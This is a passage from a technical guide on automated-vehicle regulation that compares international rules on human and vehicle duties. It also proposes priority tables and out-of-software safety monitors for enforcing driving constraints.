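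This division of duties does not require a separate safety monitor. The law firm Sidley Austin found in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the January draft of the GTR mandates no specific technology. A manufacturer can meet the requirements with one large learned model, or with a model and a monitor, if it can convince the authority that the result is safe enough or, in the United States, certify this itself.

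### The competent and careful human driver

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. In the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle presents in comparable services and situations. The UN benchmark should be stricter, because real traffic includes drivers who are tired, drunk or on the phone.

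It is also harder to measure, because nobody can observe ideal drivers. Engineers have to model one, and small choices in the model can decide whether a vehicle passes. Guidance attached to Regulation No. 157 describes a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk, then 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s². The drafters designed this model for motorway traffic, but an assessor could apply it to the pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h. The model driver hits her at about 23 km/h. If the assessor leaves out the 0.4 seconds because a person in the road is an obvious risk, the model driver stops almost three metres short of her.

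Both calculations may start from the wrong speed, because a careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the van. "Careful" describes what the driver does before the pedestrian appears, which is much harder to write as a formula than the "competent" reaction afterwards. Slowing down beforehand may also matter more, since a car at 30 km/h can brake to a stop in only 5 metres at the 7 m/s² assumed earlier.

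The same problem affects another requirement in the January draft, that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". If the car hits the pedestrian after braking perfectly from 50 km/h, its manufacturer will argue that she caused the collision, and her lawyer will argue that the speed did. A constraint must settle this in advance with a number, such as a maximum speed beside parked vans.

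Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, taking national differences into account. This is reasonable, because careful driving differs somewhat between, for example, Naples and Oslo. But it lets the manufacturer choose the standard by which the authority judges its vehicle, so an assessor should examine that choice before looking at any results.

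### EU rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 assigns almost every duty to the vehicle. It applies to transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The ADS must perform the entire driving task, detect the limits of its operational design domain, and stop the vehicle safely when it cannot continue.

The rules mention a human operator, on board or remote, only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", so the manufacturer can leave the role out. If it includes an operator, the European Commission requires it to describe what triggers a request to the operator, how the operator and the ADS communicate, and how the design prevents unauthorised interventions. The definition lists only things an operator "may" do, such as confirming a manoeuvre, so the EU approval rules give her no duties. Member states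 can add duties through their own rules on how the vehicles operate in traffic.

The regulation also avoids the problem of takeovers by allowing vehicles with both a manual and a fully automated mode to change modes only at a standstill. A person watching a film therefore never has to take control at 130 km/h. This is less convenient, but removing the human duty to take over is better than adding another warning sound.

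Before March 2026, driverless vehicles could enter the EU market only through a scheme that allowed 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for unlimited numbers, starting with valet parking. It added requirements that are unusually strict and, in places, unusually open:

- The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a maximum speed that suits the parking area.
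- The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or are already in it, in the direction of driving.
- The manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the garage.
- An operating manual must define every role that safe operation needs and name who is responsible.
- The approval authority sets the criteria for passing or failing the tests.

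No car travelling at 30 km/h can meet the second requirement literally, because it needs about 5 metres to stop on a dry surface and a child can step out 2 metres ahead. At 10 km/h the braking distance falls to about 55 centimetres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold. An absolute duty to avoid collisions therefore means, in practice, a duty to drive slowly wherever people may be hidden, and an engineer can turn it into a speed limit for each part of the garage.

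The regulation leaves open what counts as a person. The tests use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. If it specifies a standing child, the car could pass without anyone testing it with a sitting toddler. The approval authority can ask for more tests, and it should ask for one with a sitting toddler.

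### Germany's Technical Supervisor

Under amendments to its Road Traffic Act that took effect in 2021, Germany requires a driverless vehicle in an approved operating area to have a human Technical Supervisor, a role that EU approval treats as optional. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres, but does not have to watch constantly, because the vehicle must be able to drive without a driver or permanent supervision.

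The law gives her four main duties, and most of them also require something from the vehicle. She must decide whether to approve an alternative manoeuvre, so the vehicle must propose one and send the data she needs to judge it. She must deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, so the signal must reach her in good time. She must assess reports about the vehicle's condition, so the vehicle must report faults immediately. These duties depend on a radio link, and if the link fails, the vehicle must stop by itself in a minimal risk condition.

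The fourth duty fits less well. When the vehicle has stopped, she must contact the passengers and begin whatever measures traffic safety requires. The vehicle must switch on its hazard lights, but a supervisor 50 kilometres away cannot put out a warning triangle or push a taxi off a level crossing. She needs a recovery crew for that, and a company with no crew nearby has given her a duty she cannot fully perform.

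### The UK's self-driving test and licensed operator

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 begins with a test for self-driving that seems to exclude human oversight. A vehicle must be able to travel safely, legally and "autonomously", which means that its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving.

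Yet for journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. These provisions are compatible if the operator deals only with problems that can wait. She may notice smoke in the cabin, reassure a stranded passenger, or send a technician to a taxi that will not move, but the taxi must not depend on her to stop for a pedestrian.

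The word "immediate" is hard to apply to a remote operator who has ten seconds to answer a question, which falls somewhere between these cases. An assessor could settle this by asking what would happen if nobody in the control room answered for an hour. If every vehicle would continue or stop safely, the company can describe the operator's work as oversight in the Act's sense. If any vehicle would hit something, the company is relying on monitoring that the test rules out.

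Some vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who could control the vehicle but is not doing so. According to *Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, a fallback user on UK roads is expected to have this role. The user-in-charge must respond to a transition demand. The Act's authorisation requirements have to ensure that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the vehicle keeps driving safely in the meantime and can deal with her failing to respond. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, she is also protected, with exceptions, from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged, and an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for its behaviour instead. The full authorisation regime has not yet begun, so future regulations still have to set out the details of these requirements.

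### The United States and China

The United States has no federal standard for how an ADS must drive, and many of its general safety standards assume a human driver. NHTSA is adapting some of these, and in March it proposed dropping the gear-position display for automated vehicles without manual controls (NHTSA, 2026). This would remove equipment meant for a human driver without adding any requirement for the software that replaces the driver.

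States fill part of the gap. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The duties of deployment permit holders include a safety case, reports and arrangements for emergency crews. Texas treats the engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, but police generally cite the owner or the company that holds the commercial authorisation, which is sensible because software cannot pay a fine. The word "operator" in a statute is therefore weak evidence about who can stop the vehicle.

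China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system does not take over, the system must manoeuvre the vehicle to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so. This is stricter than California's requirement of a complete stop, because the car has to be able to leave a fast lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the GTR draft with more detailed provisions.

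### Human duties without a matching vehicle requirement

Regulation No. 185 requires an ADS to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions such as a police officer waving a car onto the wrong side of the road at a crash scene. Guidance proposed by the UK and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would allow those strategies to rely on people. An ADSF-1 feature could hand control to its fallback user. A driverless vehicle could depend on remote intervention, or the manufacturer could let the officer drive it.

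Each option moves the duty to someone who needs equipment to carry it out. The fallback user needs an alert that gives the reason for the handover, such as an officer waving, as well as the request to take over. The remote operator needs a view of the officer's hands, a connection that works at a crowded crash scene, and enough time. The officer needs controls she can find. But the same site lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions of Regulation No. 185 and the GTR do not address, so the manufacturer has to write the missing requirement itself.

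A useful requirement would name both the human task and the vehicle property. For example, it could say, "When the vehicle stops for an officer, it shall alert the remote operator within two seconds and send live video in which an officer's hand signals are legible at 15 metres. If no operator answers, it shall remain stopped." The numbers are only illustrations, but an assessor can test a requirement this specific, unlike "a remote operator shall assist the vehicle."

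The valet-parking rules leave a similar gap. The manufacturer must assign roles and describe strategies for unexpected incidents in the operating manual, but the performance requirements specify no alarm or display for the people in those roles. A garage attendant may therefore first hear about an incident he is responsible for from a driver.

### Vehicle requirements without a stated method of proof

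Some requirements describe a vehicle property clearly but do not specify how to demonstrate it. Germany's Road Traffic Act is the plainest example. If harm is unavoidable, the vehicle's accident-avoidance system must take account of the importance of the legal interests at stake and give human life the highest priority. It must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act does not specify what evidence would show compliance. A manufacturer can prove that no variable in a planning program represents a person's age, but a learned model might respond to age through height or posture without such a variable.

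Wording such as "shall aim to" creates a different problem because it sets no measurable result. The January draft of the GTR requires an ADS to aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. A car that brakes late and hits a wall at 40 km/h may still have aimed to do so. An assessor needs a figure to compare that speed with, such as the lowest impact speed the tyres and brakes allowed from the moment the wall was detectable.

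The European Commission proposed an explanation of when tests of the fallback response are "sufficient". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records what changed in the revised text. Manufacturers should explain why they chose their scenarios and justify the total, but the text no longer mentions numbers of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The number of users matters because even if all 20 users in a test take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

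The drafters left tests open because no single formula covers roundabouts, roadworks and a cyclist carrying a ladder, and because a manufacturer can tune its software to pass any fixed test. Regulation No. 157 could use a formula for vehicles that cut in because it covers one feature on one kind of road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the new texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

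This is a good argument against using only fixed tests, but it doesn't justify letting a manufacturer choose the measure, run the tests, and then decide what result was acceptable. Authorities can keep the flexibility and still require the manufacturer to commit to a measure and a threshold before it sees any results. UN experts still have more to settle, and the agenda that GlobalAutoRegs lists for a December 2026 meeting in The Hague includes end-to-end systems (another name for single learned models) and the assessment of the competent and careful driver.

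### All the regimes in one table

The status column is as of October 2026.

| Rules | Status | People must | The vehicle must make possible | The vehicle must do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 (Level 2) | In force | Watch the road and correct the system | Override at any time; warnings when attention lapses | Stop if the driver stays unresponsive |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | In force | Take over on demand | Time to respond; checks on availability | Keep driving after the demand, avoid specified collisions, stop if nobody responds |
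| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26, with a fallback user | Regulation: objection period runs to end of January 2027. GTR: needs national adoption | Take over on request | A readiness check before handover | Perform the whole driving task; stop if nobody responds |
| The same, without a fallback user | As above | Nothing specified for remote assistants | Left to the manufacturer where it relies on remote staff | Perform the whole driving task; aim to stop in a safe place |
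| EU 2022/1426 | In force | Nothing; an operator is optional and may not drive | Requests and confirmations, if the design includes an operator | Perform the whole driving task, recognise its limits, stop |
| EU 2026/481 (valet parking) | In force | Fill the roles in the operating manual | Override or deactivation from inside and outside | Stay at or below 30 km/h; avoid all collisions in the direction of driving |
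| Germany, Road Traffic Act | In force | Technical Supervisor: approve manoeuvres, deactivate, assess faults, help after a stop | Proposed manoeuvres with data, timely alerts, a radio link | Drive without constant supervision; stop at its limits or if the link fails |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted; full authorisation regime not yet in effect | User-in-charge: respond to demands. Licensed operator: detect and handle problems | A perceptible demand and enough time | Drive safely and legally without anyone ready to intervene at once |
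| US federal rules | General standards in force; none for how an ADS drives | Nothing specific to an ADS | Nothing specific to an ADS | Nothing specific to an ADS |
| California, Vehicle Code and permits | In force | Operator on board: take control after a failure. Permit holder: report and support emergency crews | An alert; takeover by pedal or wheel | Be capable of a complete stop |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Published; new types from July 2027 | Level 3 fallback user: take over | A request to take over | Reach a minimal risk condition, with a lane change if needed |

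## Decide who prevails when a person and a constraint disagree

Vehicle regulations give people and vehicles separate duties, but they often don't specify which prevails when the two disagree. Suppose a driverless taxi stops for a cloud of steam from a manhole because its safety monitor reports an obstacle four metres ahead. A remote operator looks at the camera image and judges that the lane is clear. If nobody can override the monitor, the taxi blocks the street until the steam thins out. If the operator can override it, she could send the taxi into a pedestrian hidden by the steam. A constraint on the driving software therefore also limits its human overseers, unless the manufacturer lets some of them override it.

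### How to draw up a priority table

The manufacturer can record its decisions in a table with a row for each source of commands and a column for each constraint. Each cell should show whether that source can set aside that constraint and, if so, with which control, under what conditions and for how long. A bare "yes" for the driver is not enough, because it might mean that one touch of the accelerator switches off the monitor for the rest of the trip.

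A command needs an override only if it asks for less caution than the constraint does. A remote operator who orders a stop has no quarrel with a rule about following distance, but one who orders the taxi to drive on may. For speed, engineers can make the more cautious command win automatically by applying the lowest acceleration that any source requests:

a = min(a_software, a_person, a_monitor)

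Braking counts as negative acceleration. If the driving software requests −2 m/s², the operator's instruction amounts to 0 m/s², and the monitor requires −7 m/s², the car brakes at 7 m/s². An override removes the monitor's term from the formula for a named person and a limited time.

The formula doesn't work for steering, because neither left nor right is always the cautious choice. It can also fail for braking, since a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. A stop request from a passenger or remote operator should therefore make the car look for a reasonable place to stop instead of braking immediately.

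The table below is for a car that has a driver's seat but can also travel without anyone in it. Examples A and B are the constraints on following distance and school buses. Example C is new and keeps the vehicle stopped after a crash or serious fault until someone or something releases it. The entries are recommendations, and each manufacturer will have to justify its own choices.

| Source of commands | A: keep enough distance to stop | B: do not pass a stopped school bus with its signals on | C: stay stopped after a crash or serious fault |
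|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | No | No | No |
| Driver | Yes, by taking over; the monitor may still weaken an input that is about to cause a crash | Yes, by taking over, after a warning | Yes, by driving manually, if brakes and steering work |
| Passenger | No; can request a stop | No; can request a stop | No; can call for help and get out |
| Remote operator | No | Only after a set wait, and if a second operator agrees | Only if the vehicle's self-checks also pass |
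| Police officer | No | Yes, at walking pace, if a remote operator confirms the officer's signal | No; can order the vehicle to stay |
| Manufacturer | Only by a signed and newly tested update | Only by a signed and newly tested update | Only by a signed and newly tested update |

### When the driver brakes, steers or accelerates

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's regulation on automated lane keeping, describes the activated system as being in "primary control" of the vehicle. The driver can still override the system by steering or braking, but it may reduce the effect of an input that would cause an imminent collision.

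This exception helps a driver who wakes suddenly and pulls the wheel toward a lorry, but it can also do harm. If the sensors miss a stranded motorist standing in the lane and the driver swerves left to avoid him, the system may detect a car in the left lane and weaken her steering. This makes a collision with the motorist more likely, even though the system calculated correctly from what it detected.

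A sensible design would reduce some of the driver's inputs more readily than others. The monitor can reduce accelerator input fairly freely, because wrongly ignoring it only makes the car slower than the driver wanted. It should need strong evidence from sensors that measure the obstacle directly before it overrides the steering wheel, since a mistake there may take away her only escape. It should never weaken the brake pedal to satisfy Example A, because harder braking does not shorten the distance to whatever is ahead.

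According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2025 draft of Regulation No. 185 contained a provision on suppressing controls, and a later paper proposed to amend it. A manufacturer that wants to suppress a driver's input should therefore cite the adopted clause rather than a summary of an early draft, which may describe a rule that no longer exists.

The handover rules are also likely to change. In late September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The ADS would keep safe control of the vehicle until the handover is complete, gradually reducing its control as the user takes over. It could increase its control again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This would cover a user who has her hands on the wheel but isn't steering through a bend, where there is no dangerous input to suppress.

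The same group wants to let the ADS refuse a handover. A feature that needs no fallback user could begin deactivating only if it judged the user available to drive. The group worries that the current wording could be misread as requiring the ADS to begin deactivating whenever the user asks. If the user was not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the ADS would end the handover and stop the vehicle. If the user had started the handover, the ADS could keep driving instead. Either way, it would have to tell the user promptly what happened and why.

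Such a refusal protects a drunk passenger who presses the wrong button. But it also lets software overrule a person, and a camera that cannot read a face behind sunglasses might keep a sober driver from taking over. The manufacturer can limit the harm by always letting the driver stop the car, so that a mistaken refusal ends her journey without endangering her. The working group that will consider these amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

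The EU's valet-parking rules leave more of this decision to the manufacturer. In one of the European Commission's tests, a person inside the moving car intervenes with the driving controls, and the car must then continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". To learn whether the person or the parking feature prevails, an assessor will have to read that strategy and should ask for it before the test.

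### Passengers and remote operators

EU law lets passengers in a fully automated vehicle ask the car to stop, but doesn't give them a way to make it go. The European Commission requires that they be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, during which the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop, compared with 14 metres at 7 m/s². The request is useful if a passenger feels ill or smells smoke, but it can't replace a brake pedal when a pedestrian steps out.

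A US federal proposal would drop the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in vehicles built solely for automated driving but keep the requirements on stopping distance, according to Just Auto, an industry news site. A passenger in a vehicle without these controls could not brake it herself and would depend on whatever way to request a stop the manufacturer provided.

Passengers sometimes have a good reason to want less caution. If a man stands in front of a taxi and threatens the people inside, a human driver might edge forward until he moved. Example A prevents this, so anyone can hold the taxi in place by standing in front of it. The European Commission's rules likewise forbid an ADS to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of people outside it. The manufacturer can still let the taxi reverse or drive around the man if there is room. If the safety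 concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle must have an audiovisual link so that passengers can call the operator.

The operator may not drive the vehicle herself. She can confirm a proposed manoeuvre only if it is safe to do so, and the ADS keeps driving throughout. If a cyclist rides into the path after she confirms the manoeuvre, the ADS still has to avoid a foreseeable collision and cannot rely on her approval, so it may have to abandon the manoeuvre.

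The manufacturer should write this refusal into the specification, for example as "If a confirmed manoeuvre would break constraint A, the vehicle shall not begin it, or shall stop it, and shall show the operator the object it has detected." Showing the object matters because an operator who sees only the word "refused" will probably press the button again. If she sees a box drawn around the object, she can tell whether it is a child she missed or a shadow detected by mistake, in which case she can send the vehicle another way.

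### Police officers

Guidance proposed by the UK and listed by GlobalAutoRegs gives examples of the instructions an ADS may receive from police and other road-safety agents: pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road, do not overtake. The instructions may come as lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. Most require more caution, so they don't conflict with a constraint. But "move out of the way" can conflict with one, because the only free space may be across a solid line or beyond a red light.

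Someone posing as an officer can cause a crash by ordering a taxi into a junction, whereas a false order to stop usually causes a delay, though the impostor may be planning a robbery. A vehicle can therefore obey a stop signal from anyone who looks like an officer and ask a remote operator to confirm any other instruction.

An officer sometimes has information that the monitor lacks. If a school bus has broken down with its lamps still flashing, she can see that the children have left and wave traffic past. Her signal should override Example B but not Example A, because her authority over the traffic rules does not change the distance a vehicle needs to stop.

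A July 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would also allow the ADS to respond by deactivating so that someone else can follow the officer's instruction. This could remove the constraints. If the safety monitor is part of the ADS, it may switch off too, leaving an officer who has never driven the car to move it through a crowd with no protection.

EU law offers a better model for moving a vehicle slowly. The European Commission limits manual driving of a fully automated vehicle to 6 km/h when it is done for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Unless the ADS has failed, it must keep detecting obstacles and help the driver stop at once to avoid a collision. The driver may stand outside and use a remote control if she is within 10 metres and can see the vehicle directly. At 6 km/h a car needs only about 20 centimetres of braking distance, so the constraint can stay active without hindering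 the driver much.

### Release from a stop

Most overrides last a few seconds, but a release from a stop returns the vehicle to normal driving for the rest of the day. The European Commission's rules (Annex II, point 5.3) let a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone. That confirmation may come from the automated driving system's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both. The amending regulation of March 2026 changes several definitions and the testing rules and adds the annex on valet parking, but leaves point 5.3 unchanged.

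The wording "or/and" allows three designs: the ADS releases itself, an operator releases it, or both must agree. The same choice applies after a crash, when normal operation may resume once the ADS or an operator confirms that the vehicle is in a safe state. An ADS can therefore end its own restriction, and a clause on hazard lights covers the case where a vehicle drives off again "automatically".

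Letting the ADS release itself from a stop is harmless when it can directly measure whether the cause has gone, as with heavy rain. Self-release is much less reliable when the fault that caused the stop could also corrupt the check. A camera knocked out of alignment by a collision may still produce sharp images at the right rate and pass its self-test. A test of the vehicle's own equipment also can't establish that nobody is lying underneath. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, because its software had misjudged the type of collision.

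Engineers call a restriction "latched" if it stays in force until a separate reset. If the driving software can perform the reset, Example C is not non-overridable, because the software can disable the check whenever its own tests pass. A specification should therefore list the causes of a stop and name who or what may release each one:

- Bad weather: the safety monitor, once its own sensors have shown acceptable conditions for a set time.
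- A lost radio link: the monitor, once the connection has been stable for a set time.
- A sensor, steering or brake fault: a technician, together with a passed self-test.
- A collision: a person who has checked around and under the vehicle, together with a passed self-test.

The last two need both the remote operator and the self-test, because the operator cannot tell from a camera image whether the brake pressure is normal, and the self-test cannot recognise an injured person. The European Commission requires cameras that let a remote operator assess the vehicle's interior and surroundings, but it does not specifically mention the space underneath, so after a collision the operator may have to send someone to check there.

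Under the European Commission's valet-parking annex, a vehicle may also leave the stopped state if someone switches it to manual and drives it away. The clause does not specify that this is the only way, so a manufacturer should state whether its parking feature can also leave that state without a person's help. A brief error in the car's estimated position that makes it appear to have left its permitted area is not a reason for the stopped state, and the car may continue at once.

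Investigators will later want to know who or what released the vehicle from its minimal risk condition. The European Commission requires an ADS to record events including requests to the remote operator, the operator's inputs, and the moment the vehicle reaches that condition, but the list has no separate entry for leaving it. A manufacturer can add one at almost no cost, naming the check or the operator that permitted the release.

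UN experts have not settled these questions either. One UK paper on GlobalAutoRegs lists open questions about what must happen after a vehicle reaches its stopped state, including whether the automated feature should deactivate. Another suggests the term "remote termination" for a person's order that disables automated features until someone rescinds it. The priority table should name who can rescind such an order. Otherwise, a cautious order given overnight may leave a hundred taxis in the street until someone finds the right manager.

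### The Waymo school-bus cases

Example B has already caused trouble on real roads. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lamps and stop sign were not visible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and 20 November. The district said five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told it about a software fix.

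In December, Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed in November. But the Austin district reported further cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. By then the district had counted more than 20 cases. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not write vehicle rules.

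In one of the January cases, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a human remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

The assistant supplied a fact, and the software acted on it. Strictly speaking, she did not override a constraint, but the effect was the same as if she had ordered the car to pass. If a manufacturer blocks direct orders but accepts any answer to a question, an assistant can still, in effect, override the constraint by answering.

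The remedy is that a "yes" should hold the car even if the monitor has detected no signals, but a "no" should not release it while the monitor detects flashing lamps or its result is inconclusive. In that case, the car waits until the bus switches off its signals or drives away, which normally takes about a minute. This would not help if the monitor had missed the lamps and reported their absence with high confidence.

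The school district had asked for a much simpler limit, that Waymo stop operating around schools while children board and leave the buses. This limit is easy to verify because it requires only a clock and a map. Like most easily verified constraints, it would also block some useful service, since people who want taxis near schools at those times couldn't get them.

### Which constraints should yield to a person

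The reason to let a person override a constraint is that they may know something the system cannot perceive, such as why an officer is waving or that the obstacle is steam. But the person may also be wrong, late or an impostor, which favors the constraint. The balance depends on the constraint, and a short calculation helps assess it for Example B.

Suppose the monitor reports a bus with its signals on, and a remote operator looks at the image. Let q be the probability that the signals really are on, e the probability that she answers "off" when they are on, and r the probability that she answers "off" when they are off. An illegal pass causes harm H on average, and a needless wait causes harm W. Letting her answer prevail is better than always waiting only if

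q · e · H < (1 − q) · r · W.

The left side is the harm from passes she wrongly permits, and the right side is the harm from needless waits she prevents. With the illustrative values q = 0.95, e = 0.01 and r = 0.99, her answer should prevail if an illegal pass is less than about 5 times as bad as a needless wait. Most illegal passes hurt nobody, but one may kill a child, and few people would accept one illegal pass to save five short waits.

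If two operators must independently agree that the signals are off, e and r are both squared, and the threshold rises to about 500. This makes a second opinion attractive for a parked bus whose lamps are stuck on. But the operators will not be fully independent, because they see the same image, with the same glare. The second operator should at least answer without seeing the first's reply.

W also grows the longer the vehicle waits. A one-minute wait behind a bus is trivial, but an hour is not, and neither is ten seconds on a level crossing. The table therefore allows an override of Example B only after a set wait, and a constraint that can hold a vehicle in a dangerous place needs a faster way to release it.

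Human priority best suits constraints that depend on traffic rules or on interpreting the situation. When a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, for example, the car can wait, and a person will often judge better than the car whether it may cross a solid line to pass. The case for constraint priority is stronger when sensors measure the danger directly and it arrives within a second or two, as in Example A.

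It is also reasonable to let a driver in the car override limits that a remote operator cannot. The driver sees the road directly, shares the danger and can misdirect only one car. The remote operator sees part of the scene on a screen, and someone who steals the operator's password might gain access to the whole fleet.

The operator watching the taxi in the steam therefore cannot order it forward. She can have it reverse and take another street if the way behind is clear. If traffic has boxed it in, she can send someone to drive it out at 6 km/h.

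## Enforce the constraint outside the driving software

The priority table has a "no" for the driving software in every column, and the manufacturer has to build a vehicle in which that is true. If it only teaches the software the rules, the car may keep its distance very well, but the software could still break a rule whenever its other goals outweigh it.

### Why a rule inside the planner can lose

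Many planners choose between paths with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for everything the engineers want the car to avoid. Suppose the formula adds 10 points for each metre by which the gap ahead is shorter than the car's stopping distance, 2 points for each second of delay and 5 points for hard braking. A path that leaves the car one metre too close gets 10 points, while one that requires hard braking and loses four seconds gets 13. A planner working as designed picks the first path because its total is lower.

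Engineers can raise the penalty to 10,000 points per metre, which ends this particular trade. But the planner calculates the penalty from its own estimate of the gap, so it adds no penalty for an obstacle that the perception software missed. Engineers can also make the planner discard every path that breaks the rule. But if a pedestrian steps out and every path breaks the rule, the planner still has to return a path, so engineers usually allow it to relax the limit.

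A single learned model may not contain a penalty that an engineer can read. It may have learned from recordings of careful drivers to keep its distance, or from the rewards and penalties in simulation that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. The rule exists only as a tendency spread across millions of the model's parameters. If engineers retrain the model to hesitate less at junctions, its following distance on motorways may change too, and they will find out only by testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that design, testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a learned system will behave only in anticipated ways, and recommends enforcing limits while the system runs.

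### A fixed limit in the actuator

The simplest place to enforce a limit is at the end of the control chain, in the brakes, steering or motor, or in the small controller that runs them. Cars already have controllers that can override the driver. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) describes how anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control do this to the driver's braking when the vehicle becomes unstable.

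The motor controller can enforce the 30 km/h limit for valet parking by reading the wheel speed and cutting power above that limit. Every power command passes through this controller, the comparison takes a few lines of code, and the wheel-speed sensors send their readings directly to it. If only a workshop tool can change the limit, it meets all four conditions for "cannot be overridden", at almost no cost.

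A speed limit enforced outside the driving software can still fail in two ways. A heavy van can roll down a ramp at more than 30 km/h with its motor off, so the limit has to work through the brakes as well. If the van also drives on motorways, the controller needs a signal that shows when the van is in a garage. If that signal comes from the driving software, the software can lift the limit by reporting the wrong location.

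A fixed limit also does not change with conditions outside the vehicle, so it suits only the few quantities whose right maximum is the same in every situation. A cap on how quickly the wheels can be steered at high speed usually prevents a rollover, but it may also block a swerve needed to avoid hitting a cyclist.

### A monitor that accepts or replaces each path

Example A, the rule to keep enough distance to stop, depends on what is ahead of the car. Engineers can enforce it with a safety monitor. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, the high-performance controller is the driving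 software, and the safe controller might only brake in lane.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposes a similar pair, which engineers often call "doer/checker", for automated vehicles. The doer proposes an action and the checker can veto it. A veto does not stop a moving car, so the checker also needs a safe controller, which makes this design almost the same as the earlier one.

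One cycle, which might take a tenth of a second, runs like this:

1. The driving software proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor compares the path with the obstacles that its own sensors detect.
3. The monitor calculates whether the safe controller could still stop the car after the first part of the path.
4. If both checks pass, the car follows the path until the next cycle. If either fails, or no path arrives in time, the safe controller takes over.

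The third step is easy to leave out. A path can be free of collisions for the next tenth of a second and still put the car too close to an obstacle to stop in time. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the car starts in a set of safe states, and that in each of these states the safe controller has at least one safe action that leads to another state in the set. If the monitor also never passes an unsafe action, then every action that reaches the actuators satisfies the constraint. The proof takes only a few lines because this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Engineers must still define "unsafe" to include leaving the set, or the monitor could approve an action that leaves the safe controller with no safe action to take next.

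Their design extends an earlier one, Perception Simplex, whose monitor finds obstacles with lidar and geometry instead of a learned model. It guarantees detection if an obstacle of height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. A distant object has to be taller, so a low one gives the car less room to stop, and the guarantee holds only up to a maximum speed. It also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. The pedestrian who steps out from behind the van is therefore outside the guarantee, although the monitor may well detect her.

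For Example A, a monitor can meet all four conditions if engineers separate it well from the driving software and give it its own sensors, or at least raw data that the driving software has not processed. For Example B, the school-bus rule, a monitor is too large to verify. The manufacturer has to pay for the extra equipment, design the switching rule for each type of vehicle, and accept some needless braking.

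### A second channel that can stop the car alone

A monitor can't stop the car if its computer loses power or the cable to the brakes fails. A second channel has its own sensors, computer, power supply and connection to the brakes, so it can stop the car on its own. The main computer regularly sends it a signal that all is well. The second channel brakes if the signal stops or if it detects that the car is about to violate the constraint.

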